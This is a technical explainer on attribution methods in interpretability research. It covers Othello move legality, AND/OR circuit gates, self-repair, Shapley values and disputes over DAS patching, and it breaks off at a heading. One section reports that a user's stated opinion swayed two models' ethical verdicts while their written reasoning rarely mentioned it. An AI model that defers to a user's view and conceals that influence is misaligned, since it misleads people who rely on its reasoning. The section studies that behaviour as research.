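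Many of these neurons responded to a pattern that makes a move legal, such as an empty square, then an opponent's disc, then one of the player's own discs along a diagonal. A saliency map should highlight these same three squares. Changing any one of them breaks the pattern, so the neuron stops raising the move's logit.

To test this, Singh and colleagues chose two patterns for each of the 60 playable squares, one diagonal and one along a row or column, either of which would make a move there legal. They set the neurons for one pattern to zero and compared positions where the move was legal through that pattern with positions where it was legal through the other. The results below are for the 48 squares outside the central four-by-four block:

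| Effect on the legal move | Legal through the ablated pattern | Legal through the other pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Average drop in logit | 1.85 | 0.68 |
| Average drop in probability | 0.062 | 0.031 |
| Probability fell below a tenth of its original value | 34 percent of cases | 8 percent of cases |
| Probability fell below a hundredth of its original value | 7.7 percent of cases | 0.8 percent of cases |

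The neurons were fairly specific to their patterns, though less so for squares near the center, perhaps because those squares share more of their neurons. But even when the neurons for a move's pattern were set to zero, the move kept at least a tenth of its original probability in about two thirds of cases. Singh and colleagues take this as a sign that the model has other ways of recognizing the same legal move. If these depend on the same board representation, editing a square affects them too, which may be why board edits change predictions much more completely than removing the neurons does.

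## Which predictions single edits can and cannot explain

An Othello move can be legal along more than one line. Suppose black can play a square that traps white discs both along a row and along a diagonal. If we recolor a disc in either line, the other line still makes the move legal. A model that follows the rules therefore gives the move about the same probability after the edit, so each disc has a sensitivity near zero, even though the move would be illegal without both lines. Li and colleagues acknowledge this limit of latent saliency maps in an appendix and leave the solution to future research.

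They also describe a smaller version of the problem within a single line. When a move traps several white discs in a row, their maps credit only the one next to the move. Recoloring that disc leaves nothing to trap. Recoloring the disc behind it gives the line a new black end, so the move stays legal. Emptying that farther square instead would have broken the line, so the farther disc's score of zero is partly a result of the choice of edit.

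### AND and OR

Li and colleagues describe Othello's rule for legal moves as an OR on top of an AND. A move is legal if the line in at least one of the eight directions meets every condition of the rule.

| Condition A | Condition B | A AND B | A OR B |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | true |
| true | false | false | true |
| false | true | false | true |
| false | false | false | false |

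A single edit changes one condition. If both conditions are true to begin with, changing either one makes the AND false but leaves the OR true. If both are false, changing either one makes the OR true but leaves the AND false.

The opening position has an example where two conditions are missing. Black cannot play C4, because the next disc in that row, D4, is black and the one after it, E4, is white. The move would need the opposite colors. Recoloring D4 alone gives two white discs with no black disc behind them, and recoloring E4 alone gives two black discs. Recoloring both makes C4 legal. Recoloring either of the other two discs on the board doesn't help, so a map of single color changes would be blank for C4. (A new black disc on E6 would also make C4 legal, through the diagonal, but the attribution algorithm only recolors discs.)

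A score of zero can therefore mean that the square is irrelevant, that another line also makes the move legal, or that changing the prediction requires a second edit as well. Using logits instead of probabilities helps only if the model's logit for a move is higher when two lines support it. Training on random games does not encourage this, since a move that is legal along two lines is no more likely than a move that is legal along one.

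### Noising and denoising

Noising patches an intact run, where all the conditions hold, to test necessity, while denoising patches a corrupted run, where none do, to test sufficiency.

Suppose the two-line move is one of ten legal moves, each with a probability of 0.10. In the corrupted run, both lines are broken and the move's probability is about zero. Noising one line leaves the probability at 0.10, so neither line is necessary. Denoising one line raises the probability to 0.10, so each line is sufficient. If a move has only one line, which needs two particular discs, noising either disc removes the whole 0.10 and denoising either one restores nothing, so each disc is necessary but not sufficient.

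Neither noising nor denoising gives scores that add up to the total to be explained. For the two-line move, that total is 0.10, but the noising scores add up to 0 and the denoising scores add up to 0.20.

Whether a component is necessary or sufficient also depends on the state of the rest of the model. Noising tests a component while everything else is intact, and denoising tests it alongside whatever still works in the corrupted run. Corrupting a prompt with random words leaves almost nothing working, as in the Nobel Peace example, so Heimersheim and Nanda recommend exploring with prompts that differ in one small respect. To confirm a finished hypothesis, they recommend varying everything the hypothesis covers, noising all the components outside it, and checking that the behavior survives.

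### AND, OR and ADDER gates in GPT-2

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, used the disagreement between noising and denoising to sort the connections inside a model. They were studying circuits, the sets of components and connections that carry out a particular task. Besides AND and OR gates, they defined an ADDER gate, where each input contributes separately to a sum.

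Their toy version has two attention heads with constant outputs, which feed a single later unit. For total input $x$, the unit computes $\max(0, x-1)$ for AND, $1 - \max(0, 1-x)$ for OR, and $\max(0, x)$ for ADDER. Each head outputs 1, except in ADDER, where one outputs 1.5.

| Gate | Both heads active | One head active | Neither active | Noising finds | Denoising finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
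| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | both heads | neither |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 0 | neither | both heads |
| ADDER | 2.5 | 1 or 1.5 | 0 | both heads | both heads |

A connection that matters only under noising belongs to an AND gate, one that matters only under denoising belongs to an OR gate, and one that matters under both belongs to an ADDER.

Most methods for finding circuits use noising alone. Those that remove connections one at a time find only one of the two inputs to an OR gate. Removing the first input has no effect, so the search discards it, and the other input then becomes necessary. The order of the search determines which input is kept. Methods that estimate every effect from gradients in the intact run miss both inputs.

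Chen and colleagues ran three existing search methods in both directions on GPT-2 small. The tasks were the John-and-Mary sentences, choosing a plausible end year for a war, and choosing between words such as "themselves" and "herself". They compared circuits of equal size, from 100 to 5,000 connections. Removing a circuit found with both directions damaged the model's performance more than removing one found by noising, which suggests that noising had missed working alternatives. The combined circuits also varied less across 30 random seeds. However, the combined circuits performed the task no better on their own, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the circuits' practical advantage hard to demonstrate.

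The gates in the John-and-Mary task make sense. AND gates mostly joined heads with different functions. For example, heads that continue a repeated pattern needed input both from heads that detect a repeated token and from heads that track the previous token. OR gates mostly joined heads with the same function, as one would expect of backups.

The labels are not certain, because they depend on how many connections each search keeps. If noising keeps more than denoising, some ADDER connections look like AND connections. Chen and colleagues assume the two numbers should be equal, which works reasonably well by their own error measure. They also checked the labels by removing one or two connections into the same component. Removing one OR connection had little effect, but this is weaker evidence because the procedure had selected OR connections for roughly that property. Removing a second AND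 connection added little to the damage from removing one, which is more informative.

A label can also change with the input. In Othello, when a row and a diagonal are both complete, either is enough to make the move legal, but when only the row is complete, the move depends on it entirely. Averaging over many boards would give the row a moderate score that fits neither case.

### Self-repair

Self-repair differs from a simple OR gate because a later component compensates after the edit, whereas both inputs to the OR gate are already active before it. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) named self-repair after the mythical monster that grows new heads. They studied it using factual prompts in a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model.

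One study measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is the amount that the layer's own output adds to the logit of the top token. The total effect is the change in that logit when the layer's output is replaced with one from another prompt and all later layers are recomputed. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because the replacement also removes information that later layers may need.

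In one example, McGrath and colleagues ablated the attention heads in layer 18, and the heads in layer 20 contributed more than before. Some later feed-forward layers, which normally lower the top token's logit, lowered it less. The model was trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, so dropout cannot explain why the model developed these backups.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended this to individual attention heads and ordinary text. They define

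$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE},$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's logit and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the ablated head's direct effect. If a head adds 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$. Many heads in the later layers of several model families showed some self-repair. It was rarely complete, and it varied so much between tokens that the logit sometimes rose after the ablation.

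Part of it requires no backup at all. Before the unembedding, the model divides the residual stream by a scale $s$ that is proportional to its length. Ablating a head that agrees with the rest of the residual stream makes the stream shorter, so the new scale $s'$ is smaller and everything that remains counts for more. For a head in the last layer of a model where nothing else can respond,

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{s}{s'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{s}{s'}\,\Delta\text{DE}.$$

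With a logit of 15, a direct effect of 0.5 and a scale ratio of 1.02, the logit changes by $0.30 - 0.51 = -0.21$. The 2 percent change in scale hides more than half of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this mechanism may account for about 30 percent of the self-repair of direct effects. They attribute another part to small groups of neurons that normally offset a head's output and stop doing so when that output is removed. They conclude that self-repair is unlikely to have a single explanation.

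#### Finding the backups

If a backup has no effect while the main component works, no measurement of individual components in the intact model can reliably distinguish the backup from an irrelevant component. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove this with a constructed example in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. Their method ablates each candidate twice, once in the intact model and once after removing a known set of main components, and ranks the candidates by how much their effect grows.

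In GPT-2 small, earlier work on the John-and-Mary task had identified three main heads that copy the right name and eight backups. Removing the three main heads lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing all eleven heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

The new ranking placed a documented backup head above another head chosen at random 94 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for ordinary single ablation and 67 percent for the best other method that used only the intact model. But when Gong and colleagues instead removed other sets of three heads, which did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40 percent, slightly worse than chance.

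They also held the eight top-ranked heads at their original outputs so that the heads couldn't respond to the removal. This lowered the logit difference by a further 0.90, compared with 0.27 for eight random heads, although the random result varied widely. So the top-ranked heads do carry out much of the repair. However, the method requires a known set of main components, and its ranking agreed only weakly with measured repair in twelve other tests, where the average rank correlation was 0.12.

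#### Standing counterweights

The backups in GPT-2 small already contributed 0.57 beforehand. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that an apparent response to damage is often a relationship that already existed. A downstream component may subtract a fixed fraction of whatever an earlier component adds. Removing the earlier component then also removes the subtraction, without any component having to become active.

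To distinguish these explanations, one has to weaken a component gradually. Ahmad and colleagues used pairs of statements, one true and one false, and asked four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters to judge them. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. If such a neuron has the value $a$ for one statement and $a'$ for its partner, they set it to

$$a(\lambda) = \frac{a + a'}{2} + \lambda\,\frac{a - a'}{2}.$$

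A dose of $\lambda = 1$ leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes the difference between the two statements, and −1 swaps their values. A backup that switches on when the signal is lost should contribute a constant amount until some threshold and then contribute more. A component that always opposes the signal should follow a straight line,

$$E(\lambda) = c + \gamma\lambda,$$

where $E$ is its contribution to the correct verdict, $c$ is a constant and $\gamma$ is negative. Of 81 downstream components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. In 52 of these it was negative, so they were counterweights, and in the other 16 it was positive. Lines fitted to three doses predicted the contributions at two intermediate doses with a median error of 9 percent of each component's range. The same test in GPT-2 small found seven counterweights among the ten attention heads it could examine.

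The evidence against a sharp switch is fairly good, but the experiments tested too few doses to rule out other smooth curves. The main experiments also cover only one task with a one-word answer. Rescaling explained at most 4.5 percent of the changes. This doesn't contradict Rushing and Nanda's larger estimate, because ablation tends to reduce the residual stream's norm, and swapping a neuron's value doesn't necessarily do so.

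The formula also shows a problem with zero ablation. If a neuron's value is 5 for the true statement and 3 for the false one, setting it to zero gives the true statement a dose of −4, far beyond the swapped value. The false statement gets a dose of 4, which exaggerates the original signal instead of removing it.

How to interpret a small sensitivity depends on which account is right. If a head adds 0.5 and a counterweight always subtracts 0.3 in response, the head's net contribution is 0.2, and a single edit measures it correctly. If a backup takes over only after the ablation, the same result of 0.2 understates how much the intact model relied on the head.

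### Joint edits and Shapley values

The direct way to expose an alternative is to edit both representations together. Let $v(R)$ be the drop in the output measure when we edit every representation in a set $R$. For two representations, the interaction is the part of the joint effect that the single effects don't explain:

$$I_{AB} = v(\{A, B\}) - v(\{A\}) - v(\{B\}).$$

For the two-line move, each single edit gives 0 and the joint edit gives 0.10, so the interaction is 0.10. For a move that needs two discs in its only line, each single edit gives 0.10 and so does the joint edit, so the interaction is −0.10.

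People often also want a score for each representation, with scores that add up to the total. The Shapley value, from the theory of cooperative games, provides one. We edit the representations one after another, record how much each edit adds to the drop, and average over every possible order:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{\pi} \big[ v(B_\pi(i) \cup \{i\}) - v(B_\pi(i)) \big].$$

Here $\pi$ runs over the $n!$ orders, and $B_\pi(i)$ contains the representations edited before $i$. With two lines there are two orders. If we break the row first, the probability stays at 0.10, and breaking the diagonal then lowers it to zero, so the row gets 0 and the diagonal gets 0.10. In the other order, the row gets 0.10 and the diagonal gets 0. Each line's average is 0.05.

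| Edit | Either of two lines is enough | Both discs in one line are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | 0 | 0.10 |
| B alone | 0 | 0.10 |
| A and B | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Interaction | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| Shapley value of each | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The Shapley values are the same in both cases. They divide the credit fairly but don't show whether A and B are alternatives or joint requirements, so reporting the interaction as well is useful. With just two representations, the Shapley value is the average of the noising and denoising scores (0 and 0.10 in the two-line case), so patching in both directions is enough to calculate both the Shapley value and the interaction.

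The compute needed to test larger sets grows quickly. A board with 20 discs has $2^{20}$, or about a million, sets of discs to recolor, and GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads form about $2 \times 10^{43}$ sets. Testing only pairs is more realistic, since there are 190 pairs of discs and 10,296 pairs of heads, but a move with three complete lines would still be legal after any pair of edits.

Sampling random orders is one compromise. Suppose each line of the two-line move has two discs whose recoloring would break it. Each of these four discs has a Shapley value of 0.025, because in any order exactly one of them makes the move illegal, and each is equally likely to be that one. Estimating the values from 100 random orders of 20 discs takes about 2,000 edited runs and gives a standard error of about 0.004. That is precise enough to separate the four relevant discs from the others, but not to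 rank discs whose values differ only slightly. Gong and colleagues mention Neuron Shapley, a 2020 method that averages each neuron's effect over many such combinations.

Their own method avoids the combinations by asking a narrower question. Once we have removed a set $M$, the effect of editing $u$ as well is

$$v(M \cup \{u\}) - v(M) = v(\{u\}) + \text{all interactions between } u \text{ and members of } M.$$

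One comparison gives the total of these interactions, however many components they involve. With three main heads already removed and 141 candidates left, the comparison takes 284 runs for each prompt. It can't show which of the removed heads a backup head was compensating for, and positive and negative interactions can cancel out in the total.

Knowing the structure of the problem can further reduce the number of combinations to test. In Othello, at most eight lines run from a square, so treating each line as one unit leaves at most 256 combinations, and usually far fewer. We rarely know such rules for language model predictions. Researchers can instead learn a mask that selects many components at once, but rewarding small sets during training favors masks that drop one of two alternatives.

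Joint edits also worsen spillover between squares, and several together may create an activation the model would never produce on its own. They can change the number of legal moves more than a single edit does, which gives more reason to use a logit difference.

### Answers of many tokens

When a model writes a longer answer, it can use its earlier words to predict later ones. Suppose it has answered a question about the Colosseum with "It is in Rome, the capital of Italy." We replace the landmark's representation with that of the Eiffel Tower, keep the original answer in place, and measure the new probability of each word. "Rome" becomes unlikely, but "Italy" stays likely because it follows "Rome, the capital of". The edit seems to have no effect on the country, although the model would probably have named France if it had written a new answer after the edit.

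The simplest measure for a fixed response $y$ to a prompt $x$ adds the log probabilities of its tokens:

$$f = \sum_{t} \log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Measuring how much an edit lowers the log probability of a given response takes one pass through the model before the edit and one after it, and involves no random sampling. It also gives the drop at each token, which is more useful than the total. An edit that lowers the log probability of one decisive token by 5 in a 200-token response lowers the average by only 0.025 per token. The measure doesn't show which tokens became more likely instead, or what the model would have written after choosing one of them.

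#### Comparing distributions along a fixed response

Comparing the complete next-token distributions at each position shows which alternatives gained probability. Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) used this comparison in *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals* to study how a user's opinion influences a model's written reasoning. They gave two models, Gemma-4-E4B-it and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, descriptions of ethical conflicts and asked whether the writer of each description was in the wrong. In one version of the prompt, the user added that they thought the writer was in the wrong.

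The suggestion lowered Gemma's accuracy from 76.2 to 72.6 percent and DeepSeek's from 72.3 to 62.5 percent. A keyword search followed by manual checks found mentions of the suggestion in only 4 of Gemma's 500 responses and 113 of DeepSeek's. Someone reading only the responses would therefore miss most of the suggestion's influence.

Im and colleagues ran the same response under both prompts and computed the KL divergence between the next-token distributions at each position, using only the most likely tokens. They then trained a small network to edit the activations at a middle layer so that the distributions under one prompt match those under the other. For DeepSeek, this removed 47.8 percent of the divergence, while a network trained to reproduce the other prompt's activations removed only 20.4 percent. For Gemma, the second kind of network could increase the divergence, so matching the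 activations more closely did not reliably make the predictions more similar.

The trained network's edits suggested that the influence passed mainly through the question's tokens and through line breaks, indentation and punctuation in the response. Because the trained network might use a route that the original model doesn't, Im and colleagues tested this by patching the original model's own activations at those positions. This recovered 16.2 percent of the divergence for Gemma and 19.3 percent for DeepSeek, which was 2.3 to 8.1 times as much as patching the same number of random positions recovered.

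The chosen positions clearly matter, but most of the divergence remains unexplained. Redundancy may be one reason. Patching these positions to remove the suggestion's influence leaves the suggestion in the prompt, where other positions can still attend to it. Some responses may also contain traces of the suggestion, because half of them were generated from the prompt that included it. Either would make the patching scores too low, but the experiment doesn't show by how much.

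#### Adding up effects over a sequence

Instead of comparing whole distributions, we can follow one kind of content through a response. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, choose a set of tokens that express a concept, such as "cannot" and "won't" for refusal, and let $q_t$ be their total probability at position $t$. The effect of an edit on the sequence is the sum of the changes in $q_t$. For a small edit that changes the logits by $\Delta z_t$, they show that

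$$\sum_{t} \Delta q_t \approx \sum_{t} \sigma(\Delta z_t)\, \sigma(r)\, \mathrm{corr}(r, \Delta z_t),$$

where $r$ is 1 for the concept's tokens and 0 for all others. The standard deviations $\sigma$ and the correlation weight each token by its probability at that position.

The three factors are capacity, responsiveness and alignment. Capacity measures how strongly the edit affects the likely tokens in general. Responsiveness equals $\sqrt{q_t(1 - q_t)}$, so it is small when the concept is very unlikely or almost certain. Alignment is positive if the edit favors the concept's tokens and negative if it favors other tokens.

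In tests with 50 concepts and four models, low capacity reduced an edit's effect by 84 percent, and low responsiveness reduced it by 95 percent. Low alignment could make an edit suppress the concept it was meant to promote. The best direction for promoting a concept also varied greatly between contexts. In most of the models, the best directions in two contexts had a cosine similarity below 0.2. A representation that scores near zero in one sentence may therefore have a large effect in another, even without any backup.

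An edit's effect also depends on its position. For the text "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is", Shafran and Geva estimated how adding a direction for "green" at each token would affect the final prediction. The estimated effect was 3.2 times larger at "green" than at the last position, seven tokens later. The last position had more than three times the capacity of earlier ones, but its alignment was 0.14, compared with 0.88 at "green".

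Adding up changes in probability across positions can hide an effect. If an edit makes the model refuse earlier, the probability of refusal tokens may rise by 0.3 at one position and fall by 0.3 at a later one, for a total of zero. A list of tokens also misses refusals phrased in other words. The formula still holds the text fixed, so it leaves out the later effects of the model choosing a different word.

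#### Letting the model write

To include those consequences, we have to let the edited model generate its own text. Shafran and Geva did this to test whether their analysis could improve edits based on probes. They restricted the probes to high-capacity directions, added the resulting direction at every step, and generated up to 50 tokens from each of 16 neutral openings. A language model then scored how well each text expressed the concept and how fluent it was. The restriction improved the median combined score by 17 to 118 percent, depending on the model, while the probes' median accuracy fell only from 93.8 to 90.4 percent. The unrestricted probes had apparently learned directions that identified the concept well but had little effect on the output.

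Scoring sampled text comes closest to measuring what a user would see, but it is also the noisiest of these measures. Two samples from the same unedited model can differ in wording and conclusion, so one pair of texts is weak evidence of an edit's effect. We would need about 800 samples from each version of the model to distinguish a rate of 50 percent from one of 45 percent by two standard errors. The score also depends on the judge, which may miss a change in reasoning that leaves the topic and fluency intact. We also cannot compare the texts token by token to find where the edit acted, because after the first differing token the model is continuing two different texts.

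## Checking that the effect is the model's own

An edit can change a prediction in the expected way without acting through the computation the model normally uses to make it. The edit may act through a part of the activation that never varies on ordinary inputs, or create an activation that no input would produce. Learned edits such as DAS are most prone to this, because training searches for any direction that has the desired effect, whether or not the model normally uses it.

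### A dormant pathway in three neurons

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give an example small enough to check by hand. A network takes a number $x$, computes the hidden values $h_1 = x$, $h_2 = 0$ and $h_3 = x$, and outputs $0 \cdot h_1 + 2 h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3$. The output always equals $x$, and it depends on $x$ only through $h_3$. Makelov and colleagues call $h_1$ causally disconnected, because changing it has no effect on the output, and $h_2$ dormant, because changing it would affect the output but it is 0 for every input.

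Let the base input be 1 and the source input 5:

| What we copy from the source run | Hidden values | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| All three values | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |
| $h_1$ only | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $h_2$ only | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $h_3$ only | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| The coordinate along $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

In the last row, the coordinate is $1/\sqrt{2}$ in the base run and $5/\sqrt{2}$ in the source run, so the patch adds $(2, 2, 0)$, the difference along the direction. The two runs differ along this direction only because of $h_1$, but the patch changes the output only through $h_2$. Judged by the output, the patch works as well as copying $h_3$, but no input to this network produces $h_2 = 2$.

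### Dormant pathways in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small, using the John-and-Mary sentences. They patched between two versions of a sentence that differed only in which name came first. Earlier work had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 send a signal to avoid the first or second name, whichever is repeated. Copying this signal from one version into the other should make the model answer with the repeated name, "John".

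They trained DAS to find a direction for the signal in two places at the last token. One was the residual stream after layer 8, which the signal has to pass through. The other was the hidden layer of the layer-8 feed-forward block, which earlier work had found to contribute little.

This block computes 3,072 hidden values, which a matrix $W_{\text{out}}$ maps to 768 outputs. A subspace of at least 2,304 hidden dimensions therefore cannot affect the output. We can split any direction into $v = v_{\text{null}} + v_{\text{row}}$, where $W_{\text{out}} v_{\text{null}} = 0$. The main test patches along $v_{\text{row}}$ alone. If the direction works by the model's normal route, removing $v_{\text{null}}$ should make little difference. If the hidden values differ between inputs along $v_{\text{null}}$ and $v_{\text{row}}$ provides only the effect on the output, like $h_1$ and $h_2$ in the small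 network, most of the effect should disappear.

Every direction in the residual stream is relevant to at least one later component, so Makelov and colleagues separated the dimensions that the three main name-copying heads use to direct their attention from those they ignore. The table gives the average drop in the logit difference between the names, where 100 percent would bring it to zero, and then the share of answers that changed to the repeated name.

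| What the patch copies | Feed-forward block | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8%, 0% | 124%, 55% |
| The learned direction | 47%, 4% | 141%, 75% |
| Its connected part | 14%, 0.2% | 128%, 63% |
| Its disconnected part | 0%, 0% | 14%, 0.4% |

The feed-forward direction fails the test because most of its effect disappears without the disconnected part. Copying the whole block even makes the correct answer slightly more likely. The residual-stream direction keeps most of its effect. It also has a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction that most changes the name-copying heads' choice between the two names, compared with about 0.03 for random directions.

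Two further checks count against the feed-forward direction. The inputs differed much more along its disconnected part than along its connected part, as a dormant pathway would require. Makelov and colleagues also replaced the block's weights with random ones and still found a direction, with an even stronger effect. DAS can therefore succeed there without a trained mechanism in the block.

In GPT-2 XL, they found directions that changed the model's completion of "The Eiffel Tower is in" from "Paris" to "Rome", and these effects also disappeared without the disconnected part of each direction. They showed that certain small weight edits that other researchers use to change a stored fact can work in nearly the same way. This would explain an earlier finding that such edits succeed even in layers that don't appear to store the fact.

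### The dispute over illusions

Makelov and colleagues call the result an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject that label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that activations naturally vary in directions that the next layer ignores, so a faithful direction may well have a disconnected part.

The paper applies the main test to $h_3$ in the small network, the one value that everyone agrees carries the signal. Removing the part of $(0, 0, 1)$ that the output ignores leaves $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. Patching from 5 into 1 along this vector gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the test seems to reject the correct answer.

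That result depends on leaving the vector at its reduced length of 0.45. Makelov and colleagues define patching with vectors of length 1, and at that length the output is 5 again. But rescaling doesn't make the test reliable in the small network. Because the output is a single number, the connected part of every direction points along $(0, 2, 1)$, so the dormant pathway also passes after rescaling. The test is more informative in GPT-2 small, where the connected part can point anywhere in a 768-dimensional space.

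The dispute also concerns what counts as a mechanism. In the small network, patching along $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ raises the output by 4, and patching along $(1, -1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ lowers it by 4. These can be described as two extra pathways that always cancel, and Wu and colleagues accept such descriptions as facts about the network's structure. Makelov and colleagues agree that the choice of description is arbitrary in this network, since rotating the hidden layer swaps the directions' roles. But they consider exact cancellation unlikely in a real model, especially because their argument implies that nearly every feed-forward block between two communicating components would contain such a pair of pathways.

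Wu and colleagues also regard the feed-forward result as a failure to find anything, because the direction changed only 4 percent of answers. A large relative drop in logit difference can mean very little. For example, the logit difference halves when the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. But in the GPT-2 experiment it started at about 3.5, so a 47 percent drop is substantial. Their objection to the factual experiment is stronger, because each direction was trained and tested on one pair of facts and so only had to produce one particular answer.

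For attribution, what we call the effect matters less than which question we are asking. The feed-forward direction is a real finding about what the model could do after an edit, but the whole-block result is better evidence about why it predicted "Mary" on this input, and it suggests that the block contributed almost nothing. Atticus Geiger, who introduced DAS and co-wrote the reply, is also an author of the conference version by Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), so the two sides did not remain entirely separate.

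### Activations the model never produces

The hidden value $h_2 = 2$ is an off-distribution state, an activation unlike any that ordinary inputs produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, by Grant, Han and colleagues, shows that such states are hard to avoid when we copy only part of an activation.

Suppose the natural activations fill a disc of radius $r$ around a center $c$. Take the source activation $c + (r, 0)$ and the base activation $c + (0, r)$, both on the edge of the disc. Copying the first coordinate from the source gives

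$$x' = c + (r, r), \qquad \|x' - c\| = \sqrt{r^2 + r^2} = r\sqrt{2},$$

which lies outside the disc. The only convex region that no such swap can leave is a box with its sides parallel to the axes. To see why, choose any combination of coordinate values that each occur somewhere in the region. We can build that combination by copying one coordinate at a time, so if no copy leaves the region, the region must contain every combination. DAS rotates the activation first, so for DAS the box would have to line up with the rotated axes.

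Whole-state patching avoids this problem where it edits, because it copies an activation the model produced. That activation may still conflict with the unedited positions around it.

Grant and colleagues then compared edited and natural activations in three settings. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, they added the difference between two average activations, and separately replaced activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions. In a 7-billion-parameter model, they used a version of DAS. They measured the gap with the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance the points in one set must move to turn it into the other. With all three methods, the edited activations were farther from the natural ones than a second natural sample was. This happened even where the edits changed behavior as intended, and Grant and colleagues stress that the gap doesn't by itself invalidate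 a method.

#### Harmless and pernicious cases

Some departures from natural activations don't affect the result. If the next weight matrix $W$ maps a change $v$ to zero, then $W(x + v) = Wx$, and nothing later can depend on $v$. Similarly, if later layers use only the sign of a coordinate, changing it from 3 to 1 leaves the result the same, even if the resulting combination never occurs naturally.

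Other departures activate what Grant and colleagues call a hidden pathway. Their example has a four-number activation and three units:

$$\begin{aligned}
u_1 &= \max(0,\ 0.75x_1 + 0.25x_2 + 0.5x_4 - 0.5),\\
u_2 &= \max(0,\ x_2 - 0.5),\\
u_3 &= \max(0,\ x_1 + x_2 - x_3 - x_4).
\end{aligned}$$

The network answers A if its units sum to more than zero. Each class has two natural activations. To turn B into A, we add the difference between the class averages, $(0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5)$.

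| Activation | Units | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | (0.25, 0, 0) | 0.25 |
| A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | (0, 0.5, 0) | 0.5 |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| First B, edited: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | (0, 0, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| Second B, edited: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | (0.25, 0, 0) | 0.25 |

Both edits produce the answer A. In the first edit, the answer comes entirely from $u_3$, which is zero for every natural activation. An experimenter who checked only the answers would still count that edit as a success.

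The same edit can also cause abnormal behavior that appears only in other contexts. Grant and colleagues extended the network with a third answer, C, and a number, supplied by the context, that supports C. The edited state gives A when that number is below 0.75 and C when it is above, although an unedited state would never give C when the number is below 1. Testing the edit in more contexts is more likely to reveal such a change, but nobody can test every context.

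Whether a departure is harmful therefore depends on the claim. A departure that doesn't affect the final output doesn't undermine a claim about that output, but it may still mislead someone studying the layers between the edit and the output.

#### Keeping edits closer to natural activations

One remedy is to move the edited activation to the nearest point between natural activations of the intended class. In the example, this turns both edited states into $(0.5, 0.5, 1, 0)$, and the network no longer answers A. Grant and colleagues take this as confirmation that the original effect came from leaving the natural region. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the new point is the average of the two natural A activations, yet the network doesn't classify it as A either. The correction also removes the effect of the second edit, which used only a unit that is active for natural A inputs.

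Their main proposal is to add a penalty while training DAS. For each edited activation $x'$, they find natural activations with the variable values that the edit is supposed to produce, and average them to get a target $\bar{x}$. The penalty is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CL}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\|x' - \bar{x}\|^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(x', \bar{x}).$$

With a small weight on this penalty, the edits in the 7-billion-parameter model moved closer to natural activations and remained as accurate. In a small artificial task with ten classes, Grant and colleagues trained on a version of the penalty alone. The distance to natural activations fell from 0.032 to 0.007, and accuracy stayed above 99 percent. The learned directions also transferred better to classes with different spacing. Across 30 training runs, the distance during training accounted for 73 percent of the variance in accuracy on the new classes.

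The penalty is a reasonable precaution, but a smaller distance doesn't rule out a hidden pathway, as Grant and colleagues acknowledge. The penalty's target is also an average, which may be unlike any real activation.

### Parts that exceed the whole

A part of an activation can have a larger effect than the whole without isolating the relevant information any better. For example, the direction that Tanyel and Ayvaz trained in Qwen2.5-0.5B moved the answer about three times as far as replacing the whole input did.

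Suppose the output is $h_1 + h_2$, the base activation is $(0, 0)$ and the source activation is $(10, 0)$. We split the difference between them along two perpendicular directions, $(0.8, 0.6)$ and $(0.6, -0.8)$:

| What we copy | Change in the activation | Change in the output |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | (10, 0) | 10 |
| The part along (0.8, 0.6) | (6.4, 4.8) | 11.2 |
| The part along (0.6, −0.8) | (3.6, −4.8) | −1.2 |

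The first part's effect exceeds that of the whole by 1.2 because the second part's effect is −1.2. Changing the input does not change $h_2$, but the first patch raises it by 4.8 and the second would lower it by the same amount. The extra effect comes from where we split the activation, not from isolating the information, which lies entirely along $h_1$.

#### The additive result

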